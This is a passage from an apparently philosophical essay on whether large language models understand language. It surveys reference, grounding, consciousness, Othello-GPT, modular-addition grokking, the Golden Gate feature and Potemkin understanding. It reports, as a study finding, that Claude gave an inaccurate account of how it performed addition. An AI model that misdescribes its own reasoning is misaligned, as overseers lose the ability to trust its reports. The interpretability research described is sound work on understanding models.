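If the argument succeeds, a model told to keep reading until it fully understands would only collect more form, which can't give it the understanding it lacks. But the extra pages might well contain a fact the user's task depends on.

### Borrowing reference from other people

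Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reject the third premise. They rely on a view of reference from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, on which a name refers to someone through a chain of use that leads back to that person. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) describes a version of Mandelkern and Linzen's main example. Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. She reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which was Gödel's work, and repeats this to her teacher. Although her only belief about Peano is false, she still refers to him, because she picked up the name from people who use it for him. A language model also picks up its words from people who use them to refer to things, since its training text is form with a history of meaningful use.

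But Kripke had added the condition that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it as others do. If someone hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark, they aren't talking about the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that no words have meaning without intentions of this sort, and that language models have no such intentions. On their view, everything a model writes is, strictly speaking, meaningless.

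They support the first of these claims with the case of Sita, who sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge her statement false, even though the sentence has a true reading that her listeners would find more natural. Her intention apparently fixes which kind of bat she was talking about. This is persuasive for ambiguous words, but extending it to all words takes a further argument about linguistic conventions.

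Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case against intentions in models is weaker. One of their reasons is that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the text is about caves or cricket. That is true only where the word enters the model. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that each layer then updates those numbers using the surrounding words, so the two uses of "bat" soon get different activations. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that developers train models only to predict tokens, so any intention a model had would be an intention to predict a token. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the "redescription fallacy". It treats the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does, and it leaves out the later training for helpfulness and accuracy.

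Other philosophers would drop Kripke's condition or find a substitute for it. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, since developers build it to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp thinks mechanical repetition can be enough. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to libraries, whose contents mean something because people wrote them. They note that this comparison is hard to apply when a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters and makes up names for its parts, because those names have no earlier use from which they could inherit a reference.

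A discovery about models' internals could overturn Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument, because they don't require conscious intentions. On their account, a speaker has the relevant intention if a thought with the right content explains what the speaker says. Researchers can look for something similar in a model, though good conversation alone wouldn't be enough to establish it. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model that writes "I now understand your request" hasn't said anything, true or false, and it hasn't really asked a question when it writes "Do you have any injuries?" But they accept that people can gain true beliefs from these outputs, and a user who takes the words as a question and mentions the knee has supplied the missing information.

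Referring to something requires little understanding of it. Lucy refers to Peano but understands almost nothing about him or about incompleteness. So even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their reply answers the charge that a model's words are empty but leaves open whether the model understands what it writes about.

### Meaning from connections between words

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill question the second premise instead. They hold that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. "Perpetual motion machine" has a meaning although no such machine exists, and so does "justice", although nobody can point at it. People reveal these relations in how they write, so a model could learn them from text. Knowing them is closer to understanding than reference is, since it resembles the grasp of connections that the cook with no buttermilk lacked.

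Critics find several gaps in this approach to meaning. If a concept's meaning depends on all its connections, then changing one belief about acids slightly changes the meaning of everything linked to them. It is also hard to see how relations among words alone could determine when a sentence is true. Millière and Buckner think the most serious problem is that it is unclear whether statistical associations learned from text amount to inferences, where one claim gives a reason for another, or only imitate them. Ned Block, who developed the approach, also required the network of concepts to run from perception to action, and a model trained only on text has neither in any ordinary sense.

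### How training might connect a model to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that meaning requires a connection to the world and argue that some language models have one. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding, including links to the senses, links between words, and agreement between speakers. They argue that only one of the five, reference, bears on Harnad's problem. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees on this point but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

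In a post about the final version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for an internal state to represent something. First, the state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain. Second, some process, such as evolution or training, must have kept the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed.

Pasta needs longer to cook at high altitude, where water boils at a lower temperature, and people who cooked in the mountains wrote about this. Suppose a model trained on their writing develops an internal state that tends to be active when a text concerns a high place. That state is linked to real mountains indirectly, through the cooks. If developers then trained the model further by rewarding accurate answers, and the state survived because it helped the model tell a user in La Paz to boil the pasta for longer, the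 state would meet both conditions.

The second condition allows for error. A frog may have a nerve signal that usually responds to flies but occasionally to bees. If evolution preserved the signal because it helped frogs catch flies, then it stands for flies, and it is in error when a bee triggers it. If the signal instead stood for whatever triggers it, it would stand for "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. Similarly, the model's state would be in error if it were active for a city at sea level.

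Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about models trained only to predict text. They think prediction may sometimes be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where keeping track of the board helps a model predict the next legal move. Harnad remains unconvinced. He allows that people can learn new words through other words, but only after they have connected enough words directly to experience, which he thinks a model never does.

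On this account, evidence about a model's internals and training history could count against the grounding argument. If researchers found such a state and showed that training for accuracy had preserved it because of the information it carries, then text alone would have been enough to give the model some connection to the world. Correct answers by themselves wouldn't show this, since the model could have memorised them.

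*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what successful grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière never claimed that it was, and they say that a system can have states with content without understanding language or having a mind. A reader of their post objects that a thermometer tracks temperature without understanding it, which is true and compatible with their claims. Their account removes one reason for denying that models understand, but someone who thinks that models do understand still has to say what understanding requires besides grounding.

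### Images, robots and tools

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that giving a model images is neither necessary nor sufficient to solve the problem. Nonzero's essay points out that a phone app can now identify an apple through the camera and suggest desserts. But a model that receives images may learn only how patterns of pixels go together with patterns of words, unless its training has also selected states for tracking what the images show. For the same reason, a language model gains nothing from being placed in a robot if it only passes commands to a separate controller. Newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics are a better case, because their developers train them on images, language, body positions and movements together. This training preserves some internal states because they help the robot bring about the right result. Searle's answer to the robot reply would apply unchanged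 to these systems.

Tools give a model another kind of contact with the world. If a coding agent deletes a file and then can't open it, its use of the word "delete" has had a consequence it can detect. Van Duijn and colleagues think this weakens the premise of the octopus story, but they note that the consequence reaches the model mostly as text in its current conversation, and changes the model's weights only if developers later train on the episode. They also know of no test of whether acting in this way changes how a model represents the words.

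The first reservation matters less for some subjects than for others. A programmer also works with a file through text on a screen, so an agent that reads and runs a program until it understands the code has much of the access a person would have. By contrast, a chatbot trying to understand somebody's knee has only what the user types.

### Whether understanding requires consciousness

Penrose offers a different reason for denying that models understand. He says that understanding, in the normal use of the word, requires some awareness, so anyone who also thinks language models have no awareness can conclude that they don't understand. Searle came to hold a similar view, and by 2010 he was describing the Chinese Room as an argument about consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument doesn't directly support this shift. Nonzero's essay goes further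 and claims that Searle's 1980 paper never mentions consciousness, but the paper does mention it, though only in passing.

In *Understanding without Consciousness*, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi distinguish the structure of meaning from the experience of grasping it. They claim that language models work with the structure but do not have the experience. Their example is a group in mathematics, which is roughly a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a square. Once mathematicians had defined groups, many facts about them held whether or not anyone was thinking about them.

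The example shows that a structure can exist without anyone being conscious of it, but not that anything can understand the structure without being conscious. A theorem about groups is true before anyone discovers or understands it. To support the second claim, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi have to rely on what models do, such as responding to context and to relations between concepts. They also argue that the mathematics of quantum theory describes meaning in both human and machine language. A shared mathematical description would be evidence of similar organisation, but a critic who thinks that understanding requires awareness could accept that evidence without changing their view.

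A thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy further challenges Penrose's premise. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you answer 12, but when you heard the question, you had the inner experience of understanding "what is the sum of 10 and 14". If what you understood depends on your experience, you misunderstood the question and still gave the right answer. That seems strange to say, especially if it happens every time and you always answer correctly. We also teach children words by how they respond, without access to what they experience.

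In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, Krzanowski (2025) argues that consciousness wouldn't be enough either. The paper gives the example of a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and draws the signs on purpose, and an Egyptologist could read the result, but the signs mean nothing to the copier. Even if a language model were conscious, its sentences might likewise mean nothing to it. Krzanowski argues that both lack the kind of commitment to a claim's truth that lets a believer be right or wrong by their own standards and recognise a mistake.

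The copying case establishes its limited conclusion, but Krzanowski's further claim that current models lack such commitment is less secure. He argues that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would produce fluent nonsense and couldn't tell the difference, and he concludes that fluency comes from statistics rather than meaning. But a child who heard only nonsense wouldn't learn what words mean either. The example suggests that meaning depends on where the training text came from, as Mandelkern and Linzen say. Krzanowski also denies that training on human feedback makes a difference, but he doesn't address the possibility that it selects states for their accuracy.

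Krzanowski and the two Sassoli de Bianchis can all be right. Consciousness would then be neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and finding out whether a model is conscious wouldn't tell us whether it understands.

If Penrose is right instead, behaviour can't overturn his argument, because a being without experience could in principle behave exactly like one with it. Findings about a model's internals could bear on it only if people agreed on which internal processes produce experience, and they don't. Krzanowski's argument is more open to evidence. He accepts that the right organisation might produce commitment to truth, but asks for a mechanism that would explain how, and more fluent answers or a larger model wouldn't provide one.

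A prompt writer cannot use an undetectable kind of understanding as a stopping condition, even if models have it. The words "until you understand" can still lead a model to ask about an injury, and the user can check whether it asked.

### Bodies and stakes

Some philosophers think that a mind needs a body that acts in the world. One textbook on philosophy and AI concludes from the Chinese Room that meaning can't develop without embodied experience. Coelho Mollo and Millière directly challenge this. On their account, internal states can acquire content through other people's experience, as ours do when we learn about quarks or ancient cities. Harnad thinks that symbols need connections to senses and movement, but he has also argued that a robot with such connections would still lack feeling. The success of a model without a body is evidence against the need for one only for people who already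 take that success as a sign of understanding. For everyone else, evidence about how internal states get their content is more relevant.

The idea that understanding requires a stake in the world is less developed. Van Duijn and colleagues mention that a model can't yet die or hurt itself in any meaningful sense, which they treat as a limit on what agents learn from acting. One could argue from this that nobody understands "dangerous" unless something can endanger them. But a cook without allergies can understand why nuts are dangerous for a guest. A defender would answer that the cook has been ill from other causes and knows what is at stake. That may be so, but the defender would still have to show that the cook's own vulnerability is part of the understanding and not just how the cook acquired it. Until someone does that, it isn't clear what behaviour or finding about a model's internals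 would count for or against the claim.

Lack of stakes also has a practical bearing on when a model should stop asking questions. The user with the bad knee bears the consequences of a wrong plan and the nuisance of answering another question. The model bears neither, so its training and the prompt determine how it balances them. The user can at least describe these stakes in the prompt, for example by saying that the knee is six weeks out of surgery and that ten more questions would be no trouble.

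## The view that models understand through learned structure

Some philosophers agree with Searle that good answers aren't enough for understanding, but think understanding depends on how a system produces them. Their standard example of a system that produces answers the wrong way is a machine Ned Block describes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

Block imagines programmers with unlimited time who list every conversation that people could type in an hour, and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly. For consistency, they give that party the personality of Block's Aunt Bertha. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the user answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, types a fourth from one of them, and so on. It can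 chat for an hour as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. Similarly, even someone who is bad at chess could play brilliant moves against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

Nobody could build the machine. Block roughly estimates that it would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. But he is arguing about what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be logically possible. He concludes that intelligence depends partly on the processing behind the behaviour, though the processing needn't resemble a human's. He would call Martians intelligent even if their psychology worked quite differently from ours. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes the argument, holding that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing, shows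 that it lacks intelligence. Block admits that he can't say much about the "richness" that the machine's processing lacks.

Language models do more than look up stored text. Millière and Buckner point out that models memorise some passages word for word but also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, and that there is a limit to how much they can memorise. A sceptic can still suspect that models rely on shallow patterns, such as which words tend to follow which, that work only for questions close to those in the training text. The models' answers alone may not settle this, so researchers also study what happens inside the models.

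Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that the sceptic's picture has become hard to defend because of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out which computations a trained network performs. Like Kvanvig and Grimm, they take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and they distinguish three tiers of it. A model has conceptual understanding when a single internal state connects many descriptions of the same thing. It has state-of-the-world understanding when its internal states are linked in ways that match the facts and, in the best case, update as the facts change. It has principled understanding when a compact procedure replaces many memorised facts. At each tier, researchers test whether the model uses the structure by changing that structure and observing the model's behaviour.

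### A concept of the Golden Gate Bridge

People refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, as San Francisco's most famous landmark, or as that orange bridge in California. A model can predict text better if it treats all of these as the same thing. The structure that would let it do so is a feature, which researchers usually take to be a direction in the model's activations. If one layer of the model computes the numbers x₁ to xₙ, a direction gives each number a weight, and the strength of the feature is

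w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked for features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the model's activations from a much larger set of units, and penalised it for using more than a few units at once. Each unit, or feature, then tends to activate for one recognisable thing. The method produced millions of features, including ones for lithium, immunology and the scientist Rosalind Franklin.

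Anthropic reports that one feature became active when the input discussed the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese or Greek, or showed it in a picture. A feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would also respond to these inputs, so Templeton and colleagues checked whether the feature was specific to this bridge. They found that it reached its highest values only when the Golden Gate Bridge was in the input.

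They then steered the model by setting the feature's strength themselves and watching how the answers changed. When asked about its physical form, Claude would normally say it had none. With the feature fixed at ten times its usual maximum, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour and suspension cables. The answer fit the question and included facts about the bridge, whereas a feature that only made the bridge's name more likely would have scattered the name through unrelated sentences. Still, that strength is far outside the model's normal range, so the experiment is better evidence of what the feature can do than of what it does in an ordinary conversation.

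The evidence that the feature is specific to the bridge is weaker than its name suggests. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that when the feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge, so the name fits only the strongest activations. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that the feature may respond weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. They also note that researchers still debate whether sparse autoencoders find the features that a model uses. Still, the experiments show that Claude had an internal state that tied together many descriptions of one object and could affect what it wrote about that object.

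### A board that researchers can edit

The second tier includes fixed facts, such as a link in the model's weights from the bridge to San Francisco. But a model deciding whether to ask another question must track a situation that changes with every reply. The best evidence that a network can do something like this comes from the board game Othello.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board or the rules. In one test, they removed from the training data every game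 that started with a certain opening move, about a quarter of all possible games. The network still produced legal moves in those games, so it couldn't have been repeating memorised games.

Li and colleagues then trained statistical models called probes to read the board from the network's activations. At first only fairly complex probes succeeded. A linear probe, the simplest kind, correctly classified squares as black, white or empty only about 75% of the time, compared with 62% for always guessing the most common state. A sceptic could reasonably say that the complex probes were computing the board themselves instead of reading it from the activations.

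Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation. The network tracked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white, so one set of rules for legal moves could serve both players. When they relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was up to 99.6% accurate.

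A probe might still find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network used its internal board, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed that board in 1,000 positions, for example by adding the "mine" direction for a square that the opponent held. If the altered board allowed ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted both the illegal ones it had included and the legal ones it had missed. Measured against the altered board, the network averaged 2.72 errors without the change to its activations and 0.10 with it. When they erased a disc, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02. Li and colleagues had also made such changes to produce boards that no legal game could reach. The network's moves fitted those boards too, which a memorised list of games can't explain.

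From about the middle of the game, however, the network often settled on the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where its whole board was correct. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg suggest that it was using a shortcut, since most empty squares are legal moves late in the game. Yet when they altered the board in 1,000 endgames, the network's moves still followed the altered board, with only 0.11 errors on average. Beckmann and Queloz also describe a 2024 analysis that found many local rules in the network, including one that updated certain squares only when someone played A4 and particular neighbouring squares were occupied. So Othello-GPT keeps a board, but it seems to assemble it from many small rules and doesn't rely on it exclusively.

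In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on Othello moves, all seven developed similar internal representations of the board, and the researchers could match the models' internal states to the board with up to 99% accuracy. The result therefore doesn't depend on one small network. But Othello is a closed world of 64 squares, each with three possible states, and Beckmann and Queloz warn against assuming that a model could track the wider world as accurately.

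### Adding on a circle

The third tier requires a circuit, a part of the network that carries out one general procedure. For example, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on modular addition, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. Their network worked modulo 113, which gives 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. They trained it on 30% of these pairs, giving it the answers but no rule.

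The network learned to represent numbers as positions on a circle. On a clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Adding them gives 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, so the sum lands on 2 without a separate step to wrap the numbers round.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and it combines two angles with the addition formulas from school trigonometry. For a = 270° and b = 150°:

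cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right. But 1 and 3, the neighbours of the right answer, score nearly as high, at 0.87. To separate the right answer from its neighbours, the network does the same calculation on several circles that turn at different speeds and adds up the scores. The table shows this calculation for 9 + 5 modulo 12 with two circles, the second turning five times as fast as the first.

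| Possible answer | First circle | Second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer leads by only 0.13 with one circle and by a full point with two. The real network used five. It did no better than chance when Nanda, Chan and colleagues removed the five corresponding frequencies from its output, and slightly better than it had intact when they removed everything else.

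### From a memorised table to a rule

The network didn't start out with this method. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the other 70%, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. Its accuracy on new sums rose suddenly to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

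Nanda, Chan and colleagues tracked the change by removing the five key frequencies at different points in training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network didn't depend on them. From then until about pass 9,400, removing them made its answers to the training sums steadily worse, which means the network was gradually relying more on the circular method. With the frequencies left in, its results hardly changed during this time, since it already got the training sums right and still failed on new ones. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, it lost its memorised answers and its accuracy on new sums rose sharply.

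The researchers penalised large internal settings, and the circular method needs smaller settings than a memorised table does. Without this penalty or something similar, the networks never switched to the circular method. With enough training data, accuracy on old and new sums improved together, with no delay.

The network began like the cook who has memorised fifty substitutions and became like the cook who knows what the acid does. If the researchers had stopped training once it answered every training question correctly, they would have had only the memorised table. During the 8,000 passes in which the rule was forming, they could not have detected it from the network's scores.

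Networks don't always learn the same rule. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier studies in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same sums, but argues that one abstract algorithm underlies them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the circular features of an even simpler network to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, so called because some parts of a network start with luckier random settings than others. Because mechanisms can differ, researchers can't infer from correct sums alone which one a particular network uses.

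### Rules and shortcuts in larger models

The Golden Gate, Othello and modular addition experiments began before 2025, and two of them used networks built for a single task. Researchers have since found similar structures in general language models. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers. The model can use it to work out that six months after August is February. So a model trained on ordinary text can learn a method much like that of the small modular addition network.

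Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku turned particular prompts into answers. As Willison (2025) notes, the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages, which would be surprising if it had only learned which words follow which in each language.

But larger models often use several methods at once. Beckmann and Queloz report that Claude 3.5 added 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations showing that the sum ends in 5 and in 95. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it used one pathway that linked the words "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and another that linked his name to basketball.

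A model that has learned a general method sometimes still follows a shortcut. Beckmann and Queloz describe experiments on models that had a circuit for following the form of logical arguments, whatever their subject. Yet the models were less likely to accept an argument from "all apples are vegetations" and "all vegetations are institutions" to "some apples are institutions" than a similar argument about fruit, although both are valid. The absurd content had activated other circuits, which overrode the one for logic. Millière and Buckner point out that people make similar mistakes, since they more readily accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion.

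In 2025 Merullo and colleagues partly separated the two kinds of mechanism. They measured how much small changes to different parts of a model's weights would harm its performance across many inputs. A part that stores one fact matters only when that fact comes up, so it matters less on average than a part that many tasks share. When they removed the parts that mattered little on average, the model became worse at reciting text and answering questions from memory, but it mostly kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a passage it was given.

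### From structure to understanding

Beckmann and Queloz consider an objection to treating such structures as understanding. Any system that predicts complicated data well will have internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the data, but that doesn't make those variables *about* anything. For instance, a trained classifier might find jet streams in a climate model's variables, though nobody would say the climate model understands jet streams.

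They reply that Othello-GPT's board is easy to read with a linear probe, that its geometry resembles a real board, and that it affects the network's moves. The first two points are weak. A structure may be easy for people to read without the network using it, and Li and colleagues found traces of a board-like layout even in probes trained on random data. The third point is much stronger, because a variable that merely correlated with the board wouldn't change the moves when researchers altered it.

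Even a state that affects a model's behaviour might not represent anything, since a state that represents something must also be able to misrepresent it. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, training gives states a function, which provides a standard for when they misrepresent. Millière and Buckner describe how to look for an actual mistake. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". Researchers can check whether its activations encode the subject as plural, change only that encoding to singular, and see whether the model now writes "is". If it does, an internal error about the subject probably caused the wrong verb. Such a test could go beyond correlation and show that the model represents the subject as singular or plural, but that is still far from understanding the sentence.

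Beckmann and Queloz argue that the addition circuit meets the main conditions in philosophers' accounts of explanatory understanding. It relies on true mathematical relations, unifies thousands of facts, is more compact than a table of them and gives correct answers to new questions. But a pocket calculator does all this for ordinary addition, and few people would say that it understands arithmetic. Block could answer that the calculator's intelligence belongs to its designers, whereas the network found its method from examples. That is a good reason to credit the network with the discovery, but it is less clearly a reason to say that the finished circuit understands something the calculator doesn't, because an engineer could build the same circuit by hand.

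The circuit is also very narrow. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained it for one modulus, and it has no link to clocks, calendars or any other use of modular addition. Most people would expect someone who understood modular addition to make some of those connections. Llama's module is a better candidate for understanding, since it is part of a model that can also discuss months and appointments. "Principled understanding" seems a generous name for what the small network learned, but it does describe the change from memorising sums to computing them.

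Whether any of this counts as understanding depends on what one means by the word. These experiments don't refute Searle's or Penrose's arguments, but they are evidence against the view that models only count which words follow which, because that description doesn't fit the board or the circle.

Beckmann and Queloz limit their comparison of models with people. They describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, and compare its output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and mostly work alone. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people can also override them and look for a few principles that explain many things. They therefore hold that a model's understanding can't support the trust we'd place in a person who gave the same answers, because even if the model has the right circuit, a worse one may produce its next answer.

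### Understanding without knowing it

None of the three tiers requires a model to have access to the fact that it understands. Othello-GPT can't report that it is tracking a board, because its vocabulary consists only of 60 moves, and the addition network can only output a number. Chatbots can describe what they do, but the description may be wrong. Anthropic reported that Claude added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a calculation of the final digit, but when asked how it had done so, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. This is probably because it learned to describe arithmetic from people's explanations, but learned to do arithmetic by having to get the answers right.

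A model could therefore understand some code but keep reading it, because nothing connects that understanding to its decision to stop. Or, without having formed the relevant structure, it could write "I now fully understand" because people often write this at that stage. Beckmann and Queloz mention features that seem to track a model's confidence in an answer, which might provide the missing connection, but they describe these as scattered and isolated checks.

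When a user tells a model to keep reading until it understands, the model's weights normally stay fixed, so it can't change the way the addition network did. It can still build a picture of the material in its activations, as Othello-GPT does in every new game. It is less clear whether a model can also discover a new principle while it reads. Beckmann and Queloz thought that models were poor at this, partly because of the models' results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that each require working out a new rule from a few examples. That evidence is now out of date because newer models have scored much higher, but a high score by itself doesn't show whether a model found compact rules or combined many shortcuts.

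Researchers can also define a complete picture of an Othello board exactly, as the right state for each of the 64 squares. There is no comparable definition of a complete picture for a request for a workout plan.

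## The view that understanding is a set of abilities to be tested

Some researchers would replace "does the model understand?" with questions about what it can do with some material and how far that carries over to new cases, because these abilities are what matter to users. Someone who wants a workout plan, for example, needs it to spare their bad knee, and to still spare it next month when they switch from the gym to swimming. They don't need to know what the model's activations look like. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly separates competence at tasks from human-like understanding and suggests asking which concrete tasks a system can reliably perform.

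Nobody can test every ability, though. A teacher sets a few questions and assumes that a student who answers them could answer many others. This mostly works because students who have one of these abilities tend to have the others. Anyone who treats a good summary as a sign that a model has understood a document makes the same assumption about the model, and several experiments suggest that the assumption is often false for models.

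### Tests made for people

Language researchers were evenly divided in 2022 over whether a model could learn to understand from text alone. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, thought the available tests relied on assumptions about how people think and so couldn't settle the matter.

Their example is BERT, an early language model from Google. In one test, BERT was given short arguments, such as that felons should be allowed to vote because a person who stole a car at 17 shouldn't lose full citizenship for life. It had to choose which of two statements fitted the argument, "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony". It did nearly as well as people. Another group then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice. When they removed these cues from the test, BERT did no better than guessing,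 so its earlier score had come from spotting those words. People taking the test would hardly notice such a pattern, so their scores reflect reasoning.

Tests of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe, have the same problem. In one classic story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and forms a false belief about what is inside. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original test but often failed the altered one. A later study found that many of these errors disappeared when researchers spelled out what a transparent bag lets people see. A single failure can therefore mislead as easily as a single success, since the model may have been able to reason about beliefs but missed the fact that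 people can see through a transparent bag.

Mitchell and Krakauer concluded that AI might have produced new modes of understanding, suited to different problems much as species are suited to different environments. They expected large statistical models to do best on problems that require enormous amounts of recorded knowledge, and people to do best on problems where knowledge is limited and causes are strong. Their survey doesn't define understanding, but *Understanding Understanding* (2024) offers a framework that defines it in terms of questions, answers and explanations that people can vary to suit the case.

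### Two scientists and a falling object

If a model passes a test, that could be what its understanding consists in, or only a sign of it. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, separate these positions with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of observations for one second, two seconds and so on. EQUATION uses a formula from physics, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time:

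d = ½ × g × t²

LOOK-UP gets 83% of an exam right and EQUATION only 76%, because EQUATION's formula ignores air resistance and LOOK-UP's table doesn't. Dr Benchmark holds that performance is at least part of understanding, and prefers LOOK-UP. Dr Decode prefers EQUATION because its internal structure captures how distance depends on time. Chen and colleagues call Dr Benchmark's account ability-based and Dr Decode's model-based, but don't choose between the two.

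However, an ability-based account doesn't have to agree with Dr Benchmark about these two programs. Suppose the examiner asks about 2.5 seconds, which isn't in the table. EQUATION answers 30.6 metres, and LOOK-UP has no entry. If the examiner then asks about the Moon, somebody can change g from 9.8 to 1.6 and EQUATION will answer 5 metres. Someone who cares only about abilities can prefer EQUATION for these reasons without looking inside it. Block's conversation machine, which LOOK-UP resembles on a smaller scale, has the same weakness once a conversation runs past an hour.

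Accounts based on internal models can also require abilities. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) defends a model-based account on which deep learning systems often understand, though they fall short of scientific understanding. The account requires the internal model to be adequate for the system's purposes and at least to yield sufficiently accurate predictions, so an internal structure that never helped the system predict anything wouldn't qualify.

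The accounts differ on whether a system understands when it holds information but doesn't act on it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports such a case in Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model that read short medical cases written by physicians. A probe on its activations separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's written answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. The 53-point gap the paper reports between these figures isn't meaningful, because AUROC measures how well cases are ranked, while 45.1% is the share of hazards caught at one particular cut-off. Still, the activations clearly held information that the model didn't use in its answers. Dr Decode could credit the model with some understanding of the hazards, but a patient whose doctor relied on its answers would get no benefit from that understanding.

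Chen and colleagues also insist on saying which system is supposed to understand, such as a trained model alone or the same model with tools or a person's help. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes models that write out a correct algorithm but make mistakes when they carry it out step by step, usually by losing track of a changing value. Similarly, when a model plays a board game against itself, pieces appear or vanish between moves. Both problems go away if the model can pass its algorithm to an ordinary program that runs it, so the model with its tool has an ability that the model alone lacks.

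### Explaining a rhyme scheme and failing to rhyme

GPT-4o correctly explained, when asked, that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. But when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, then recognised the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that were all façade.

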